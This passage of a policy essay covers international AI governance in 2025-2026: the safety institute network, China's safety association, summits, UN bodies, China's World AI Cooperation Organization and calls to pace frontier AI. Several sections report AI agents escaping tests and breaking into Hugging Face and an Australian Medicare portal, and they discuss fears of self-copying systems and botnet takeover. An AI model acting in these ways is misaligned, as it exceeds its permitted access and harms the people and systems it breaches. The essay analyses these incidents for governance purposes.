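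The third exercise relied mostly on published tests and produced advice about method, which made it close to the safest kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues describe. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for evaluators outside government. They plan to work next on testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China could have taken part in much of this without learning any member's secrets, so secrecy alone does not explain why it is outside the network.

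### China's own safety association

China launched its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing universities and research centres, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. It mainly represents China in talks abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself.

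The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry, all members of CnAISDA, have run safety evaluations. These range from checking for content that the Chinese government dislikes to testing whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test could approach CnAISDA, but would have to run the test with one of these members.

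The association's unclear status complicates this. Its leaders credibly claim to have the government's support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish the exact relationship. A British or American official might reasonably wonder whether CnAISDA could keep test results confidential as promised, or make a Chinese company hand over a model. The uncertainty also helps, because CnAISDA's experts can discuss catastrophic risks without committing Beijing to anything.

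DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted at CnAISDA's launch that China's role in the AI safety institutes' meetings and joint tests had been uncertain since the institutes became a formal network. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance describes a later CnAISDA workshop with more than 70 participants, including members of British, American and Singaporean delegations to a Shanghai AI conference. A workshop is a much smaller step than a joint test, but it lets the two sides compare methods.

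Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in international discussions, less because it fears catastrophe. If so, inviting CnAISDA to a test on fraud or languages would give China something it wants while the network gave up little. An invitation would also show whether CnAISDA can bring in Chinese developers. The testing practices that Washington and Beijing plan to discuss in their own dialogue could serve the same purpose, but would leave out the other nine members.

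### What scientists have agreed without their governments

American and Chinese researchers have worked together more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data. Still, most American papers on the subject had no foreign co-author.

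The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners and also a leading figure in CnAISDA. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice in September 2024, they recommended research on verification.

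The participants speak only for themselves. They can endorse a limit on self-copying systems, but they cannot make a company test for self-copying or give a rival's inspectors access to a data centre. For the same reason, they can agree more easily than diplomats, who must consider what each sentence would oblige their government to do.

Their statements may still have had some effect. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese experts brought ideas home from such meetings and used them to press for a Chinese institute. This is plausible, because several of the same people were involved in both. But it is hard to separate the experts' influence from the Chinese government's wish to have an institute once Britain and the United States had theirs.

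The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, came out of a conference hosted by Singapore's government. The participants were researchers from universities, companies and institutes in several countries, including the United States and China. They divided safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They also identified work that competitors could share out of self-interest. The document gives scientists a common agenda, but it does not commit any government to funding the work.

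Governments have so far funded joint safety research mainly with allies. In July 2025, Canada's institute signed a $1 million partnership with Britain's to study alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Frontier developers spend far more than that on training a single model.

Experience with nuclear security suggests that talks between experts can outlast official ones. China and the United States opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Rivalry between the two countries has since stopped official work, but experts met at the centre again in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting. Such contacts cannot replace official work, but they help the people who could restart it stay in touch.

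Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the 1970s, the United States was far ahead in every part of the field and China was eager to learn. With that lead, the United States risked little by sharing what it knew. China now trails in AI by only months, so American officials have more reason to fear that shared knowledge will close the gap.

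### When a leader gains by giving safety technology away

In the early 1960s, the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevented a soldier who seized a nuclear weapon, or an officer who acted without orders, from setting it off without the right code.

Sharing the lock's design with the Soviet Union made sense partly because it could reduce accidents and was simple enough to explain safely. The lock also did not make Soviet weapons more powerful or accurate, and Soviet engineers could build their own version without American parts or inspectors. The Soviet government had reason to use what it learned because it also wanted control over its own officers.

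The last two conditions are easy to overlook, but a safety technique protects the leader only if the follower is able and willing to use it. Publishing a technique achieves little if it works only on one company's models or slows models down so much that a competitor would switch it off.

In the 1990s China showed interest in similar technology, but the United States declined to share it. Washington still had an interest in preventing a Chinese accident, but by then the locks were more complex and more closely built into the weapons, so a full explanation could have revealed something about American warheads.

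A simple way to detect that an AI system is trying to copy itself might resemble the early locks, because American developers could publish it and Chinese developers could adopt it without seeing any American model. A method that requires detailed knowledge of how a particular model works would be more like the later locks. In that case, the leading state might share the goal and a test of whether a developer has met it, and let the other side find its own method.

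Safety technology can also encourage people to take the risks it is meant to reduce. A commander who trusts the locks on weapons may spread them among more bases, and a developer that trusts its controls may give an AI agent more freedom. This is a good reason to test controls before relying on them, but a weak reason to withhold better controls from a rival.

### Whether safety research also makes AI more capable

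Some AI safety research also makes models more useful, whereas a lock on a nuclear bomb adds nothing to its explosive power. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made them much better assistants, which helped turn them into commercial products. An American official could fairly object that sharing the next such technique would help Chinese companies compete.

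In the third joint test, South Korea's testers compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that the larger ones usually behaved more safely, with one exception in the fraud tasks. This is some evidence that safety and capability go together, but it does not show that safety research made the larger models safer. They could equally be safer because more capable models are better at recognising criminal requests.

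Canada's testers found almost the opposite in Farsi, where the smaller model leaked sensitive information less often than in English, apparently because it was too weak in Farsi to carry out the harmful instructions. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as capability improves. Capability can therefore help a model recognise a danger or cause one, and a safety score alone doesn't show which effect it had.

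The objection is strongest against sharing an unpublished technique that makes a model more reliable over long tasks. If the leading state already has the technique, only the follower gains from the exchange. The objection is weaker against joint research on a problem neither side has solved, because both get the result at the same time, although the side with more computing power can probably do more with it. The leader loses nothing by sharing techniques that are already public.

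The objection is much weaker against research that does not change the model. A common definition of an AI incident, or a method for confirming how much compute a developer used, will not make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues add that a state worried about advancing dangerous capabilities may have reason to avoid some safety research even without a foreign partner.

When sharing a technique would reduce danger but also help a rival catch up, the leader has to weigh the danger removed against the lead lost. Sharing a method that prevented a rival's system from escaping human control could be worth losing several months of lead, because an escaped system could also attack the leader, but sharing one that only made a rival's chatbot more polite would not.

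## Summits, the United Nations and the states furthest behind

States without frontier developers have the most say in large international meetings, where they outnumber the United States and China. Since 2023 governments have held four AI summits, started a dialogue at the United Nations and, at China's invitation, founded a new organisation in Shanghai. These efforts have brought the states furthest behind considerable attention, but little computing power and almost no protection.

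### What these states ask for

In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Most of what poorer countries ask for is access to AI, a say in shaping it, protection from harm caused elsewhere, or freedom from rules that others write.

Access to AI includes computing power and reliable supply, as well as permission to use a chatbot. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Access that depends on one supplier can also end suddenly, as governments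 saw in 2026 when Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy specialists about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The specialists said that many members wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models.

States asking for a voice want to help write the standards. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely use technology designed elsewhere or receive norms they had little part in shaping.

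Protection is harder to get. Even Australia, a rich American ally, waited twelve weeks to hear about the Medicare intrusion, and a poorer country might never hear about a similar one.

Protection from AI risks can conflict with freedom from others' rules. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). For example, a ban on publishing the weights of strong cyber models might protect a poor country's hospitals from criminals, but it would also take away the best models that the country's own engineers can run without a foreign company's permission.

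These states also disagree about the remedy. At the same debate, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. It would bind the countries that joined it, so it would need the consent of the United States to restrain the most capable developers. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global AI hub to spread the benefits, which South Korea can start with whoever wants to join.

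### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The four summits gradually moved from the dangers of frontier AI to the distribution of its benefits, and the number of signatories roughly tripled.

| Summit | Main text endorsed by | Major AI power that declined | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Severe harm from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China | Frontier risk, alongside innovation and inclusion |
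| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | United States (and Britain) | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | None | Access and development |

Britain invited few countries to the Bletchley summit and kept its subject narrow. The declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Both the United States and China signed it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign, because most of the others were not invited.

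Ministers in Seoul went further on frontier risk than those at any summit before or since. They agreed to work out thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, such as by evading human oversight or giving real help to a nonstate actor seeking chemical or biological weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China took part but did not sign. But Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, joined 15 other companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

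The French hosts prioritised open and inclusive AI, jobs and the environment, and their statement said little about the thresholds. China, India, Germany and the African Union were among the 61 signatories, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

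India then hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Safety was now one subject among several. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists seven pillars for cooperation, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, skills, and secure and trusted systems. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration, recognising the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". Three more countries joined later.

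The United States signed this declaration a year after rejecting the one in Paris. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* points out that the principles are voluntary. Signatories don't have to provide chips or money, and a text that encourages countries to adopt AI suits American companies that want to sell it to them. India did better, since its technology minister announced more than $250 billion in commitments to build infrastructure there, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. But investors were responding to a market of more than a billion people and a large supply of engineers, which few other countries at the summit could offer.

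The change of subject was only partly a loss for safety. The Bletchley summit produced a stronger warning partly because it left out most of the countries with other concerns. A frontier AI agreement that needs those countries' help, for instance to screen DNA orders, will probably have to include something they want. The summits have not yet produced an exchange of access for safety work. Participants at Seoul asked for safety work without offering access, while those at New Delhi promised access but asked for little safety work in return.

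### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations offers these states a permanent place in the discussions, which the summits don't. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted in August 2025, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. It limited both to civilian AI, so neither deals with the military questions on which most countries have outvoted the United States.

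The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and speak for themselves. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four seats between them. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*, the members come from countries including Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the United States. Like the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the panel's members cannot commit any government to anything, but governments appointed the panel's members.

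The panel reviews existing research and publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance then discusses it for up to two days. Its topics include safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open models. The resolution gave neither body its own budget. It directed the UN secretariat to support them from existing resources and invited donations.

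Developing countries accepted this as a compromise. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the delegate said the bloc had shown considerable flexibility but still demanded help with building capacity. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have demanded one, as it did that morning on an unrelated text about former Soviet states.

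The United States did object six months later, when the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members. Its delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, the Inquirer reports.

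The American complaint overstates the panel's powers, because a body that is not allowed even to recommend a policy can hardly regulate anyone. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about what other countries might demand later. If a UN panel keeps reporting that two countries hold nine-tenths of the computing power, other countries will have a respectable source to cite when they ask for a share of it or a say in its use.

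The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN invited all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

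At the meeting the panel presented a preliminary report. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. They reported that the software tasks AI agents can complete were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late. They made no recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

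More than 1,500 written submissions to the organisers allowed a rare direct comparison of priorities. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. These priorities may conflict less than they appear to, because a ministry needs staff who can test a model or trace an AI agent through its network before it can use a safety rule. Governments may also have asked for capacity because the UN already runs training programmes and cannot restrain a laboratory in California.

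The dialogue's two chairs published a summary, not a negotiated agreement. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they wrote that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI, and that no single government, company or institution can govern it alone. They also called for capacity as well as access. With capacity, a country can adapt, test and reject a foreign model as well as use it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had gone further in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for financing and measurable progress. The summary cannot oblige anyone to provide either.

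The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They have a stronger mandate than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for governing AI. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. US opposition may matter more then than it did in the vote on the panel's members.

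Some leaders have gone directly to the companies. In July 2026 the presidents of Rwanda and other small states joined executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic on a commission of about 44 people that the UN's telecommunications agency set up. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The executives control chips and models that the General Assembly cannot order anyone to share, but what they offer will depend on what their companies stand to gain.

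### The Security Council briefing

Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can bind every member state, as it did with Resolution 1540. On 23 September 2026 France convened a Council meeting on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

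Amodei made the most specific requests. He wanted agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Of these, incident reporting would most help the states furthest behind, because it could give every country the kind of warning that the United States and China have so far promised only to each other.

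According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Delangue argued that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself, and cited his company's use of a Chinese model after the July break-in. For a country that cannot count on American permission, his experience is a strong argument for keeping open models available.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and to limit international work to sharing best practices. Developing countries also ask for domestic expertise, but they disagree with him about who should pay for it and whether countries that have it should then help write the rules.

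The Council heard the speakers but took no decision on their requests. The United States can veto any binding resolution, and Trump has left little doubt that it would. The day before the Council met, he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow globalist regulation of AI in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). In September António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a less demanding alternative, a shared framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. Governments could adopt such a framework without the Council, but it would not bind a country that stayed out.

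### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has used the American refusal to present itself as the more generous power. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" before an audience that included many delegates from developing countries. The plan offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

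On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). WAICO is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), and its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Ten members are African and 12 are Asian (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Shanghai conference that followed drew representatives from 102 countries and international organisations (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026), which means many of the governments represented there had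 not signed.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Chinese officials usually call it a platform, which suggests a body that organises training and projects, and perhaps drafts standards, rather than one that inspects laboratories or licenses models. China's economic planning agency released an action plan at the conference, separate from WAICO, that covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

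Beijing says it is answering a request from the Global South to narrow the divide in AI, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). An opinion article in the state-run Global Times argues that no country can resolve AI's risks alone. It accuses American companies of using those risks to keep competitors out, and Washington of using them to justify chip controls. This account has some support outside China. Governments that chose to join the organisation knew about Chinese interests, and a founding member has more chance to shape it than a country that receives its standards later.

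Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence. Even Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards and infrastructure. Specialists in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western members, few high-level signatories and few African participants. The last point is debatable, because ten of its 29 countries are African, a large share of the organisation but a small share of Africa's 54 countries.

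These two views can both be true. If WAICO trains civil servants in Addis Ababa to run health services on Chinese models, Ethiopia gains skills and China gains a customer who would find it expensive to switch. It is less clear what membership adds, since anyone can already download China's open models. The same specialists thought that Beijing had done more to build capacity abroad through these releases than through diplomacy. Members would gain something new if China gave them computing power or let them outvote it on standards.

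Some countries avoid choosing between the two groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A state that belongs to both can compare their offers, which gives each power a reason to improve its own. This works only as long as neither power demands exclusivity.

### What middle powers can bargain with

A middle power is a country with substantial wealth or technology that is neither the United States nor China. Several control something frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory those chips use, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals. In principle, these suppliers could make safety tests or incident warnings a condition of sale.

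Using this leverage would be dangerous for the countries that have it. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can also restrict their export, and South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for defence. China can retaliate as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU have since joined Pax Silica, so they are using their position in the supply chain more to work with Washington than to bargain with it.

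Large markets give governments safer leverage. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in the EU to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A company can respond by launching late in Europe or not at all, and European governments worry about falling further behind. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. A small country that made similar demands alone would risk losing access to the models.

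Hosting data centres also gives a country with cheap energy and land some influence. This influence is weak before construction, when the company can still choose another site, and grows once the buildings and power lines are in place. But the operator will want new chips every few years, and the host needs the US government's approval for American chips.

These weaknesses are the main argument for joint action. Some campaigners have drafted treaties that middle powers would lead. President Emmanuel Macron of France made a less confrontational proposal to the General Assembly in September 2026. He said every region should build its own computing power, large language models and AI industry, and should be able to audit the systems it uses without depending on a few private companies. Countries too small to do any of this alone could take part if neighbours shared the cost.

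The strongest doubt concerns scale. Countries outside the United States and China together have about a tenth of the leading computing power. A region that wanted to catch up would have to buy most of its chips from American companies under American export rules, so it would still depend on the United States. Macron also said that France intends to compete in the frontier race, so its interests may differ from those of partners who mainly want protection from the race.

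This doubt applies less to the proposal for independent audits than to the proposal for regional frontier models. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can test the leading models well even though American companies own them. But its access to closed models depends largely on their developers' goodwill and Britain's close relationship with the US government. A group of countries with a large combined market could demand access as a condition of sale, and a company might prefer one shared audit to a dozen national ones.

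Britain will have a chance to organise something of this kind when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain wants to agree a single set of global principles and standards to make AI development transparent and safe (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union all belong to the G20, so poorer countries would have some representation. But the United States and China are also members, and because the G20 works by consensus, either could block an agreement. Middle powers that wanted a binding condition on American models would probably have to agree on it among themselves first and accept that some companies might stop selling to them.

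## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the dispute over responsibility

In the summer of 2026, people who build the American frontier models began asking for a way to slow their own work. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter about it, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan. A worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Trump refused to slow down, China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and officials in each country treated the other country as the main problem.

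### What the letter and the essay asked for

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. The software developer Simon Willison lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei among its 1,324 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Automated AI development here means the growing use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems.

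The signatories wrote that the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier on purpose, and asked for help in creating them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. People who disagree about when or whether to slow down could therefore sign the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request named no rival country, but an international effort without China would leave out the only close follower.

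Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The US government could already delay individual products. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company can continue its research while a release is delayed, and the signatories wanted to be able to slow that research.

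Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

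Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so, but he does not want them to stop training models.

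His plan starts with evaluators from outside organisations working inside each company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

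Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. He also wanted to keep China behind during the talks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he supported doing this through restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

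In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

### How Washington and Beijing replied

Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). He also called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cites an earlier answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and benefit from it. A costly rule can protect a large company from smaller competitors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei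 wrote. His motives deserve scrutiny, but they don't settle whether the danger is real. Outside investigators had examined the Hugging Face attack, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his plan within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI also hinted that a deal could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

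David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that nobody could check its compliance anyway. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him alongside the Chinese replies, which were less definite than he suggested. On 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) reports the same remarks and adds his call for open and inclusive development. Guo objected to how American executives talked about AI and China, but in the remarks these outlets report, he did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

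The state press was harsher. The Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" and said it would preserve an American monopoly. But Chinese publications don't reject caution altogether. In an article about superintelligence, China Daily recommended slowing down "a bit" to lay a foundation for safety. It also argued that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent reckless development.

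Some Chinese commentators want the United States to act before any bargaining begins. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing, wants American companies to disclose their risks first. Associated Press quotes Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, as saying that substantive talks could take place only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies too. Neither demand is a refusal to talk, but an American official could reasonably ask what China would do in return.

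### Who creates the danger

The two governments often argue about different things because they use "responsibility" in different senses. It can mean having created a risk, having a duty to disclose and fix it, or being obliged to give something up to reduce it. The country that created most of a risk usually has the strongest duty to disclose it, but other countries may also have to make sacrifices.

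China has a strong case that American companies create most of the risk of losing control of AI. They have the most capable models and most of the computing power, and they are trying hardest to automate AI research. Their agents attacked Hugging Face and entered the Australian Medicare portal. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Most of these models are closed, so foreign governments can't examine them and may hear of a problem only when the company chooses to publish it. No Chinese system is known to have escaped as the American ones did, so a Chinese official can fairly ask why the US is lecturing China.

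As with misuse, the known cases are mostly American partly because American companies look for them and publish what they find, so the record is weak evidence that Chinese systems have caused none.

The American case is strongest on misuse. Chinese companies give away models that trail the frontier by months, often with weak safeguards. Anthropic has also accused a group of using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. If both claims are right, Chinese developers make dangerous capabilities available to criminals, and parts of the Chinese state use American models for spying. Slower American research would delay the next dangerous capability but would not withdraw models already released.

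China can reply that open models help defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, and that American companies are the first to develop most dangerous capabilities. The United States can reply that a developer which publishes a model still chooses which safeguards to include. Each country is mainly right about the danger it describes, because American companies create more of the risk of losing control of AI, and Chinese releases create more of the risk that a criminal gets unsupervised access to a capable model.

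### Disclosure, repair and the duty to prevent harm abroad

International law partly answers the question of who must disclose. For decades states have accepted a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning British ships of mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, which was enough without proof that it had laid them. A state may therefore have a duty to warn about a danger it did not create.

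In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what this care involves for hazardous activities. A government should require its permission for the activity, assess the risk in advance, notify the states likely to be affected, and consult them about preventive measures. In an emergency it should warn them without delay. It may withhold information vital to its security or to protecting industrial secrets, but should still cooperate in good faith. The commission's articles are not a treaty, although some reflect duties that bind states anyway.

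For frontier AI, such care would require more than the American and Chinese governments now provide. The American government would have to know which laboratories run tests from which an agent might escape, set conditions for those tests, and warn any country whose systems an agent had entered. Even if OpenAI had not noticed an intrusion, the government might still have been at fault for failing to require proper monitoring. The Chinese government would have to assess models before a Chinese company published their weights and consult other states about serious risks. The standard of care rises with the danger and with a state's means, which partly supports China Daily's claim about advanced countries but would also require more of China than of Kenya.

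The law fits AI imperfectly. The commission limited its articles to harm from the physical consequences of an activity, which may exclude data theft. Governments also disagree about whether a duty of care binds them in cyberspace. If a criminal in one country misuses a model published by a company in another, it would be hard to show that the company's government caused the harm. The duty is clearest when an American AI agent escapes during a test and disables a hospital abroad.

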